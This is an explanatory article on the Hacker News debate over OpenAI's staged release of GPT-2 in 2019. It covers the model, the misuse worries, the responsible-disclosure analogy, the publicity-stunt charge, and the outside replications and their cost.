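# The Hacker News debate over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

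## What did OpenAI withhold, and what is Hacker News?

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that generates text by predicting which word comes next. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared people would misuse the full one. Over the next nine months it released three larger versions, the last on 5 November. AI researchers, journalists and programmers argued about the delay from the first day. Much of that argument took place on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and startup founders. Its users resumed it in 2026, when far stronger models were in daily use.

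### The model

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. The probability of a whole passage is then a product of such steps:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in real text. To write, the model picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. For its published samples, OpenAI limited each pick to a short list of the most probable words, a method called top-k sampling.

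OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, describes a full model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find good pages, OpenAI collected links from the forum Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", roughly net votes. GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of the previous model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the training data.

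Researchers cared mainly about what the model could do without special training. The technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, argues that building a separate training set for every task would be very hard to scale, and plots results on reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering against model size. The full model scored 63.24% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The previous record was 59.23%, and people score more than 95%. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to, the model reached 70.7%, up from a previous record of 63.7%. It did worse than specialised systems at translation and summarisation.

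Most people remember GPT-2 for a story about unicorns. OpenAI gave the model two sentences of invented news about a scientist who finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote Andean valley. GPT-2 continued the story as a news report. It named the species "Ovid's Unicorn", introduced an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz, and quoted him. It also gave the unicorns four horns. The story gave the withheld model a nickname, as in Boing Boing's *Why didn't OpenAI release the "Unicorn" version of its AI storytelling software?* *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)* (surprisetalk, 2026) brought an old Slate article back to Hacker News, where the user johnfn recalled the unicorn passage as perhaps more astounding than anything from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

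OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen its examples by hand, and they made GPT-2 look better than it usually was. A good result usually took a few tries. About half of the attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

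On 14 February OpenAI released the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, the code for generating text with it, and the paper. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the dataset and the training code. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, called this unusual in a field where researchers normally share trained models freely.

The weights, a file produced by the costly training run, were the important part. Anyone who has the file can run the model unobserved on their own machines and train it further on new text, which is called fine-tuning. In OpenAI's own example, a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews could write reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. A company that offers a model only through its website can cut off an abusive user or close the service, but it cannot disable copies of the weights that people have already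 downloaded. Withholding the weights therefore let OpenAI keep the option of releasing them later.

The announcement lists four misuses that OpenAI could imagine:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

OpenAI also listed expected benefits, such as writing assistants and better speech recognition. It noted that political actors were already using fake accounts and organised teams to harass people into silence, and worried that cheaply generated text would add to the cheap fake images, audio and video. In its charter, then almost a year old, OpenAI had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

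OpenAI's announcement attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It described the decision as an experiment that might serve as a case study for a field that would eventually need rules about publication. The phrase "too dangerous to release", which appears in the titles of both 2026 Hacker News threads on the subject, is not in the announcement.

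OpenAI also called the release of the small model an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, that means telling a vendor privately about a flaw and publishing it after the vendor has had a limited time to fix it. The analogy is loose because no vendor could fix the public's habit of believing what it reads. OpenAI hoped instead to give researchers, governments and readers time to prepare.

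OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results and publish them. It claimed only that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first, and would give the AI community more time for discussion. By that reasoning, a copy made by outsiders would not in itself prove the decision wrong, though a quick and cheap one would reduce the benefit of the delay.

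Three of the seven people who signed the post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic, a rival laboratory whose own restricted release revived the argument in 2026.

### When did it become a staged release?

Staged release means publishing larger versions of a model step by step, with time in between to watch for misuse. In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. It did not announce a staged release or commit to any further version or date. Readers noticed this omission at the time. On 17 February, somebody posted the news to Hacker News under the title "OpenAI won't publish full GPT-2 (yet?) because it's too good".

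OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update it added to the February post. Anyone who opens that page now sees both texts together and can easily assume the plan dates from February. In November, OpenAI itself referred to "our original staged release plan". It may have had such a plan in private, but critics who said in February that it had not promised a full release were right about what it had published.

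| Date in 2019 | Version | Parameters, first count | Parameters, later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Small | 117 million | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 345 million | 355 million |
| 20 August | Large | 762 million | 774 million |
| 5 November | Full | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million |

The two columns of parameters describe the same models. OpenAI switched to the higher figures during the summer and later, in a note in its code repository, attributed the difference to an error in the earlier posts and paper. Comments from early 2019 therefore use "117M" and "345M", while later ones use "124M" and "355M". Training the small version has since become an exercise for hobbyists, and Willison (2024) linked to a recipe for doing it from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

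In May, OpenAI judged the medium model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and thought many others could already train a similar model. It shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research.

OpenAI later released the large model with *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019). The follow-up reported research by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 articles from a larger batch, as a propagandist presumably would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

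Detecting generated text also looked hard. OpenAI put the accuracy of existing automatic detectors in the low to mid 90s, in percent, and thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. The gap matters at scale because a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people.

OpenAI now said for the first time that it planned to release the full model, "in a few months", unless its partners' findings or misuse of the large version changed its mind. Neither did, and OpenAI completed the series on 5 November by publishing the full model's weights. *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) said that the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

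### Hacker News and its owner

Y Combinator, a California firm that invests in early-stage technology startups, has run Hacker News since 2007. Its readers are mostly programmers, founders and others in the technology business, and some of them have used the systems they argue about. In the April 2026 thread, the user ramoz described fine-tuning GPT-2 on the US government's purchasing rules and demonstrating it to an agency's finance chief. The task was a contract for janitors, but the model began producing text about Trump, Russia and the CIA.

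The site can also make a young company well known. In *Ask HN*, a thread where users described how they had benefited from the site, a founder of the web-design company Webflow recalled a post that stayed in first place for most of a day and brought in more than 25,000 sign-ups.

Any registered user can submit a link or a question to Hacker News. Each upvote from another user adds a point, and the software ranks submissions by points and age, with some adjustment by moderators. Comments appear below each submission, with replies indented under the comment they answer. Votes also affect the order of comments, and established users can downvote them, but only a comment's author can see its score. Users can also flag submissions or comments they think break the rules. Enough flags will hide a comment or push a submission down the rankings, which the user an0malous said had happened to the April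 2026 thread.

Points measure how many people thought a link deserved attention. They are a poor guide to opinion about OpenAI, because readers who found the decision absurd also had good reason to upvote the announcement to get it discussed.

Y Combinator, which owned Hacker News, had ties to OpenAI. In February 2019 its president, Sam Altman, was also co-chairman of OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015. Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of Y Combinator, was among OpenAI's first donors. In March, a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, Altman gave up the presidency and became chief executive of OpenAI LP, a new company that allowed the nonprofit to raise money from investors. Y Combinator thus had some interest in OpenAI's reputation. The threads contain many hostile comments, which suggests that moderators did not shield OpenAI, although a deleted comment would leave little trace.

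### The threads

Hacker News users returned to GPT-2 whenever there was news. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a third-party list of posts about the company, lists the points received by 41 submissions from 2019. The February announcement of GPT-2 ranked third with 426 points, behind Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in OpenAI (1,119) and MuseNet, a music generator (814). The follow-up of 20 August received 160.

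Both 2026 threads started from old articles, on days when Anthropic was in the news. The April thread began within hours of Anthropic announcing that only selected organisations would get its model Claude Mythos Preview. The June thread, *GPT-2: Too Dangerous To Release (2019)* (AbuAssar, 2026), linked to a 2022 blog post the day Anthropic put a related model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale.

| Thread | Date | Subject | Points |
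|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (the launch thread) | 14 February 2019 | OpenAI's announcement | 426 |
| *OpenAI releases larger GPT-2 model* | 4 May 2019 | The medium model | 234 |
| The replication thread | August 2019 | OpenGPT-2, a copy made by outsiders | No figure |
| *OpenAI Releases Largest GPT-2 Text Generation Model* (the full-release thread) | 5 November 2019 | The full model | 266 |
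| *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)* | 8 April 2026 | Slate's article of 2019 | No figure |
| *GPT-2: Too Dangerous To Release (2019)* | 9 June 2026 | A blog post of 2022 | 45, early on |

The 2019 figures come from Plushcap. Its list appears to cover only links to OpenAI's own site, which would explain why the replication thread is missing. The list also leaves the number of comments blank. The June figure comes from a snapshot taken when AbuAssar's post had four comments, and the discussion grew much longer afterwards.

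Independent websites store copies of the threads. The copies from 2019 lack user names and votes, and the copy of the launch thread prints many comments twice, so an argument that appears five times there may come from fewer than five people. The copies from 2026 keep names and times but not scores. All of them are good evidence that somebody made a given argument, and usually of how others replied. They don't show how many users agreed with it, or what people who read a thread without commenting thought.

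## What did Hacker News users say in February 2019?

Most of the launch thread is about GPT-2's writing and how OpenAI produced it. In the few branches about the decision to withhold the full version, users argued about openness, likely misuse and possible defences. In February 2019, many academics and Twitter users suspected a publicity stunt, but that suspicion hardly comes up in the thread.

### Admiration, and an argument about size

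Users enjoyed the samples. One read OpenAI's file of unselected output and summarised the stranger pieces, including a recipe for rice and beans that turns into 40 steps for updating an Xbox and ends in fried soup. Another wrote, "My days as a novelist are numbered." A few found the text suspiciously good and wondered whether GPT-2 was stitching together memorised passages. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, thought the technical paper had largely answered that worry. Lowe (2019) explained in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that the model's samples overlapped less with its training data than ordinary human writing did.

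Users had a long technical argument about model size. One noted that GPT-2's scores had risen steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the number of parameters, and took this as proof that language models could improve without new designs or theories. Others objected that the transformer, the design behind GPT-2, was a new idea from 2017, and that people learn to write from far less text. One user calculated that a person would have to read 219 pages a day for 20 years to get through a tenth of GPT-2's training data.

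This argument was relevant to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model, though few users made the connection. If GPT-2 was a known design trained with more data and computing power, anyone with enough money could build one from the published description.

### Was OpenAI still open?

One user accused OpenAI of abandoning its charter's commitment to share AI broadly "under the excuse of 'safety'". The user also thought faked video and audio were a far bigger problem than faked text. Someone replied by quoting OpenAI's prediction in the charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, which is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI had broken a written promise.

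It doesn't answer the complaint about Dota 2, a video game that OpenAI had trained programs to play. Users pointed out that OpenAI got a lot of publicity from those programs but didn't release the code or the trained model. "Surely there's no safety issues there?" one asked. The example suggests that OpenAI sometimes kept work private for reasons other than safety, though it doesn't show that the worry about GPT-2 was insincere. Another user listed some of OpenAI's backers, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, as useful for interpreting its mission statement.

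A more cynical user thought OpenAI was protecting the advantage it had gained by collecting the data. Another user called scraping 80 gigabytes of text trivial and noted that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, already held petabytes. If so, OpenAI gained little advantage from the dataset, and withholding it did little to protect the public, since an attacker could gather similar text. Someone replied that the obstacle was computing power. Google had trained BERT, its 2018 language model, on a cluster of 64 specialised chips, and GPT-2 had about five times as many parameters, so an independent researcher without funding could not hope to train it.

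The cynical user also denied any danger, because the internet was already full of human-like text that was "mostly bullshit anyway". Lowe replied that people are strongly influenced by how many others around them seem to hold a view, so a machine could do harm through quantity even if each message was no better than what a person would write. Lowe added that it would let groups that could not afford thousands of writers run the kind of campaign that governments already ran.

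### States, amateurs and leaked hacking tools

The most substantial exchange about withholding the model began with who could still get the technology. One user argued that only governments and very well-funded organisations would now be able to build models of this size, which was the opposite of what OpenAI wanted. The user asked why OpenAI didn't give the model to thousands of students and amateur researchers, who could work out how to detect its output.

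One user replied that state actors might misuse the model, but giving it to every script kiddie (an unskilled attacker who uses other people's tools) "almost guarantees someone will misuse it". The user compared this to leaked government hacking tools, which criminals use to steal as much as they can before anyone fixes the affected systems, and cited WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 attacks that spread to computers around the world.

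The examples only partly fit the argument. Both attacks used code leaked from the US National Security Agency, but the American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on the Russian military, not on amateurs. The attacks are better evidence that leaked tools spread quickly, even among skilled attackers.

The next user to reply argued the opposite. This user thought the danger of generated text lay in unexpected attacks. Amateurs would be sloppier and easier to notice, so many clumsy attacks would push people to adopt safeguards sooner. That is plausible if the public needs to see an attack before it acts. But OpenAI had already given a warning in its announcement, and the user offered no reason to think that safeguards existed and only needed to be adopted.

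Another user agreed that withholding the model would delay misuse, but expected a bad actor to eventually train a similar one and share it. The user argued that researchers should therefore assume criminals will one day repurpose everything they build, and asked how the Manhattan Project would have gone if its scientists had worked in public and anyone could have copied the bomb instantly. Someone replied that German scientists had published much of the groundwork, and that one of them, Otto Hahn, felt personally responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima.

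*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a piece of research but could not have produced it themselves. Releasing code mainly helps the less skilled, and releasing weights mainly helps those who cannot pay for training. By this reasoning, the first user was right that withholding the weights would barely hinder a rich government, but releasing them would barely help one either. The disagreement is therefore about whether, among everyone else, defenders would achieve more with the weights than attackers would.

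Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, sided with the first user on this. He estimated that training a copy would cost roughly $100,000, and thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign power spending that sum to expand an existing disinformation campaign. He saw only one practical defence, which was for the people under attack to use the same tools to identify the disinformation and push back. He compared them to Wikipedia's volunteer writers, who have created more than vandals have destroyed. Shevlane and Dafoe leaned the other way because they thought one should count all the likely wrongdoers, not only the most capable. They also rejected the argument that somebody else will publish anyway, saying that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

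### Flooded forums and the trouble with detection

Several users imagined what generated text would do to sites like Hacker News. One expected a "debatepocolypse" in which people would have to slog through plausible gibberish on every forum. Another worried that junk websites would use it to climb Google's rankings. A third said that feeding GPT-2 the opening of a typical Nigerian-prince scam, along with a few details about each recipient, would make phishing fully automatic. Automated phishing had a precedent in SNAP_R, a 2016 program that, according to Packt Hub, learned to write phishing tweets aimed at particular people.

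Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, explained in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) why forums were especially exposed. Lobbyists already faked popular support, a practice called astroturfing. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to end net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, fake comments could be spotted because their wording was almost the same. A language model could word each comment differently at almost no cost. Such comments would be short, so GPT-2's tendency to become incoherent in long passages would matter less.

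Some users in the launch thread hoped for software that could recognise machine-written text, and one proposed a competition to build it. Others expected such software to work only for a while, because an attacker can train a generator against the detector until its output passes. Later research at the University of Washington supported this worry. A team there built Grover, a model that writes fake news so that researchers can learn to spot it. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the team used a detector to filter out Grover's more obvious articles, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them first.

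According to Packt Hub, AI Village, a group of security researchers, noted that bots can be detected by when they log in and what they do on a site, as well as by what they write. This would help a platform that can see such records, but not a reader looking at a single comment.

One user wanted to replace central policing with a "web of trust", in which readers would rate the people they know and software would work out how far to trust everyone else. Another objected that readers would shut out dissent. Zelikman raised the same objection, and added that you may trust a friend without trusting everyone your friend trusts. He found the other remedies no more attractive. Checking everybody's identity would end anonymity, and requiring longer posts would work only until the models improved.

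### Was this responsible disclosure?

In the launch thread, users briefly disputed whether a language model resembles a hacking tool. One user, who had spoken at the hacker conference DEF CON, urged researchers to think about text generators as security people think about "exploit" code, which takes advantage of a flaw. Someone replied that they were "a box of innocuous tricks often needed for good purposes", which become convincing once somebody adds enough computing power. The comparison matters because OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a practice designed for software flaws.

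The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published the fullest criticism of that comparison later in February. It objected that OpenAI had borrowed a respected term to justify something different, but took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model.

The EFF pointed out that OpenAI had no vendor to warn, because the weakness lay in society. This is mostly right, although big social networks could partly fill the vendor's role. Shevlane and Dafoe note that Facebook employed many AI researchers and spent heavily on countering misuse. A company with those resources could probably have worked out the threat without a warning.

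The lack of a fix is a more serious problem for the comparison. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and many computers then install the fix automatically. Social habits are harder to change, and people often have good reasons for them. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by how they sound, which nobody would want to remove.

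Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine *The Gradient*, thought public awareness could protect people from deceptive technologies, such as doctored photographs. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he distinguished these from destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which people cannot protect themselves from just by knowing about them. A deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let even schoolchildren alter photographs, and society coped because everyone had heard of it.

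Zelikman wrote his essay as a reply to Zhang, and the magazine published both. He accepted that awareness helps but doubted that the history of Photoshop would repeat itself. He argued that people mostly use pictures to support what somebody has told them in words. Readers therefore lose little by learning to doubt striking photographs, but having to doubt every written comment would make the internet much less useful to them.

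The two also disagreed about how good GPT-2 was. Zhang thought none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse, and at first he described the unselected ones as much worse than the showcased ones. He corrected the essay after Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that he had looked at the wrong file. Zelikman cited GPT-2's perplexity on LAMBADA, the last-word test. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates the program is left with for the next word. GPT-2 lowered the best score from 99 to 8.6, and people score 1 or 2. That is a large improvement, but perplexity only measures how well a program predicts words, so it doesn't show whether the program's text could persuade anyone.

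Even if awareness is the best defence, OpenAI could raise it without releasing the weights. Many people learned from the announcement and the headlines that such a model existed. Zhang expected freely available models to reach a wider public through websites and art, and Howard thought the technology would stay "abstract and mysterious" to people who could not try it. Both are arguments for letting the public use GPT-2, which OpenAI could have allowed through a website while keeping the weights private.

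Responsible disclosure also sets a deadline, and OpenAI had given none. The EFF argued that no length of delay would have made sense, since the risk would only grow as powerful institutions built their own models. Zhang would accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a date. Zelikman would also have supported a fixed delay if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would use the time, but he thought an open-ended refusal put more pressure on them.

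Howard defended the delay by comparing a release without warning to a "zero-day", a security flaw that attackers can use before anyone has had time to prepare. He was reluctant to make such releases normal in AI. He expected someone to copy GPT-2 within a couple of months or somewhat longer, which would leave "some breathing room" for discussion. Most of what the EFF wrote does not undermine this modest claim, because a warning can be useful even where no vendor or complete repair exists. Howard still would not say whether OpenAI should release the model, since releasing it would bring misuse sooner but withholding it would leave people with fewer defences.

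The EFF also objected that responsible disclosure ends in publication, which OpenAI had not promised. In August, OpenAI announced a plan to publish, which made its conduct look more like the responsible disclosure it had cited. Unlike with a software vulnerability, though, there was still no vendor to notify and no patch to wait for.

AI Village, whose members knew the original practice well, thought AI researchers did not yet have a way to release risky work responsibly. Packt Hub quotes the group as saying that truly dangerous AI should be locked up, "but after we verify that it's a threat". The EFF likewise objected that OpenAI had listed dangers without seriously assessing them, and asked it to give academics the full model.

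Like OpenAI, its critics borrowed from computer security when they argued that secrecy never works and that openness helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in software, where flaws are easier to fix. They tentatively expected publication to do more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases. Their paper deliberately leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress. Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, two OpenAI employees who worked on GPT-2's release, commented on a draft.

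### The press briefing and the charge of a publicity stunt

Before telling anyone else about GPT-2, OpenAI emailed selected journalists who agreed to an embargo, meaning they would publish nothing before a set time, according to The Next Web (2019). The EFF noted that some of them also got to use the full model. The stories therefore appeared together on 14 February. *The Guardian* told readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse", and *Wired* called GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public". Another *Guardian* headline, relayed by Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*, attributed that judgement to the model's creators.

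Researchers were angry about this. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, wrote on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet. She told *The Verge*, in an article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), that closed research put academics at a big disadvantage. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

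Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made the case at more length on his blog. Lipton (2019) thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work that dozens of labs might have produced within a month or two, and that withholding it therefore achieved nothing. A reader called Kaj replied that OpenAI had admitted others could copy it and only wanted time for a discussion. Lipton answered that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for a serious discussion.

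The stored copy of the launch thread contains no charge that direct. The closest remarks are the complaint about publicity for the Dota programs and a link to Wikipedia's article on the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. One likely reason is that the thread opened on the day of the announcement, when users had the samples and the paper, and the press coverage only became a story in its own right over the following days. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a later post about GPT-2, describes the charge as the main response selected by Twitter and the news, which it says favour anger. Researchers were more divided, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) recalled that some had considered the decision a smart precaution.

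The embargo proves that OpenAI wanted and planned for press coverage, but little about why. Embargoes are routine, as The Next Web acknowledged in an otherwise scathing article, and an organisation that sincerely wanted a public debate would also have called reporters. OpenAI's representatives later said they had never meant to claim that GPT-2 was known to be dangerous, only that they could not be sure it was safe. That distinction was easy to miss in an email that was half about the model and half about the ethics of releasing models in general. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had also told MIT Technology Review that the team "quickly discovered" how easily GPT-2 produced malicious-looking content.

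Lowe recognized that OpenAI had an incentive to seek publicity, since it was a nonprofit and attention probably brought in donations. He believed its staff were sincere, but he knew many of them personally and conceded that outsiders could not tell. Five years later, in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalled his own "naive earnestness" and OpenAI's "very confident claims". That sounds more like overconfidence than deception, though Clark is not a neutral witness. OpenAI's choice of who saw the model first is harder to excuse. If it wanted to know how dangerous GPT-2 was, outside researchers could have told it more than reporters could.

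## Did cheap copies show that the caution was marketing?

Two attempts to copy the full GPT-2 became public in the summer of 2019. Students made both, using computing power that Google had given them for free. One student, in Munich, kept his model private. Two others, at Brown University, published theirs in August, and Hacker News users argued in the replication thread about whether OpenAI's caution had been marketing.

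### Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the project took him about 200 hours. He spent €600–800 of his own money collecting data and testing code. The expensive part was about a week of training on a large cluster of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud programme lent him the cluster without asking for formal qualifications, and he thought it was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

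On 6 June, Leahy (2019) published his plan to release the weights on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He then talked for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI. He found them open and respectful, and learned that they had debated the decision more than their announcement suggested, but he still wasn't convinced.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, changed Leahy's mind. His argument, which had little to do with GPT-2 itself, was that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model and that researchers needed to agree on safety norms before then. He warned that if they ridiculed colleagues who delayed a release, everyone would learn to skip precautions. Leahy concluded that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns even when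 the concerns turn out to be wrong. On 13 June he announced that he would not release the model, although he stood by most of his original case for releasing it.

By then he also knew that the model was poor. He had measured it again with OpenAI's help and gave the results in his *Addendum* (2019). Its perplexity on LAMBADA, the last-word test, was 109.47 (lower is better), compared with 8.63 for GPT-2, and was worse than the record GPT-2 had broken. His earlier figures were wrong because, among other mistakes, he had let test data mix with training data. He doubted that the model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2.

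Leahy admitted that this discovery at first made him more inclined to publish, since a weak model could do little harm. He held back mainly to show good faith, and partly because somebody might use his weights as a shortcut to a stronger model. His failure is also evidence that GPT-2 was hard to copy. He had OpenAI's paper and at least as much hardware, but differences in the training setup still ruined the result.

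### OpenGPT-2

The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded two months later. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues wrote that two master's students with no experience in language modelling could reproduce many of GPT-2's results, so an "overwhelming number" of others could too. However, a user in the replication thread pointed out that one of the two students already had a peer-reviewed paper in language processing.

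They modified the code for Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news model, to train the way GPT-2 had, and kept Grover's settings almost unchanged. OpenAI had not published its dataset, so they built their own from Reddit links, much as OpenAI had. They removed near-duplicates, very short documents, and Wikipedia, because many tests draw on Wikipedia. They tried several times to get details from GPT-2's authors, without success.

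The team published the finished weights, a page where anyone could try the model, and the dataset, OpenWebText. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the dataset became popular again when interest in chatbots surged.

Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. One user in the thread, who had created two of those datasets, thought this was as close a replication as anyone could expect and said the copy clearly beat the 774-million-parameter version OpenAI had released a few days earlier. Another user objected that GPT-2 was famous for handling many different tasks, while the Brown team had tested only how well their model predicted words. That is a fair objection to the word "replicated", but it matters less for the argument about misuse, because a spammer needs fluent text,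 not a good reading comprehension score.

### What did a copy cost?

Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000. This was the market value of the computing, which Google had donated, and they noted that slower methods would be much cheaper. An independent estimate for OpenAI's own model comes out close to theirs. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, based on 32 TPUs running for a week at $8 an hour each:

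32 × 168 hours × $8 ≈ $43,000

By January 2026 Karpathy could train a slightly better model in about three hours for $73.

Some comments in the replication thread said the article had first put the whole project at $500,000, ten times the $50,000 price of one run, because the team needed many runs to find good settings. They said the team deleted the figure after a reader commented on it. One user suggested it was a typing error. The figure does not appear in the surviving article, and the article's statement that the team barely changed Grover's settings conflicts with the explanation. The only evidence for the $500,000 is therefore anonymous comments, possibly all by one person. Still, the price of one run is a minimum, because a single run does not guarantee a good model, as Leahy found.

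| Price | What it buys | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| About $500,000 | Ten training runs, to find settings that work | Individuals, most small companies, and small criminal or political groups |
| About $50,000 | One run with settings that somebody else has found | Most individuals, including script kiddies |
| €600–800 | Leahy's own expenses, with training time donated by Google | People without the skill, or without access to free computing |
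| Nothing | A download of OpenGPT-2's weights | Almost nobody |

A government could afford any of these sums, as users had already said in February. But a spam business or a small political organisation might risk $50,000 and not $500,000. Even the lower price was high for honest users. One user in the Netherlands noted that data scientists there rarely earned much more than €40,000 a year.

After the Brown team published its weights, the cost of training no longer offered any protection, because people could use the team's model without training their own. Another user reported that the model ran on a graphics processor provided through Colab, Google's online programming service.

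### Did withholding buy time?

OpenAI withheld its full model for almost nine months, but a comparable one was public after about six, so the last two months or so of the delay achieved little. The first six are harder to judge, because copies were held back partly by technical difficulty and partly by groups that evidently chose not to publish them. In its August follow-up, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model.

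Yaroslav Bulatov described one such choice in the April 2026 thread that surprisetalk started. Around the time of GPT-2, he and Ben Mann trained Transformer-XL, another language model, outside OpenAI. They planned to publish the result as a sort of "GPT-2.5", until "our OpenAI friends pushed us to keep weights closed". Another user said they would take a grudge against such friends to the grave. Bulatov held no grudge, and replied that GPT-2 "wasn't that great of a model", so a release would mostly have brought publicity, which his team had already gotten from its blog post.

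Bulatov was recalling events from seven years earlier, and he didn't report what reasons his friends gave. But his story and Leahy's both suggest that persuasion, as well as cost, delayed public copies. That delay was possible only because OpenAI had not released everything in February, and its warnings about misuse gave other groups more reason to hold back. Nobody can say how many weeks persuasion added, and OpenAI's own researchers did not know. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that before the announcement they had been unsure whether and how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems. Afterwards they were largely unable to find out how far the replication efforts had got.

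By OpenAI's own analysis, the delay did least against the most capable attackers, and the people it did affect were a less immediate threat than the company had feared. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential wrongdoers into three groups: people with little skill or money, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded professionals such as state-sponsored hackers. They expected staged release to affect mainly the first two groups, but thought the professionals were the most likely to have both the means and the motivation to misuse GPT-2. They also watched online forums and found that the unskilled talked about misuse but showed little ability to carry it out.

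Cohen went further and argued that the delay did harm. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best available tools for recognising text they had written. OpenAI had partly met this objection in May by publishing samples from all four versions, which researchers could use to train detectors. Without a model's weights, though, a researcher cannot fine-tune it as an attacker would and check whether a detector still detects its output.

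AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown copy as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. This is true, and Solaiman and colleagues had conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version, because motivated people could reproduce the rest. But the Brown team needed six months, free computing and another group's code, and even a temporary delay can be useful if somebody uses the time. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for a model this easy to copy, but might set a precedent for later ones.

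### "All just marketing"

In the first comment in the stored copy of the replication thread, a user argued that the replication showed OpenAI's drama about withholding the model was "all just marketing", because a government, "or even just a motivated third party", could easily find $50,000. Someone replied "I guess it worked", since Microsoft had by then put about $1 billion into OpenAI.

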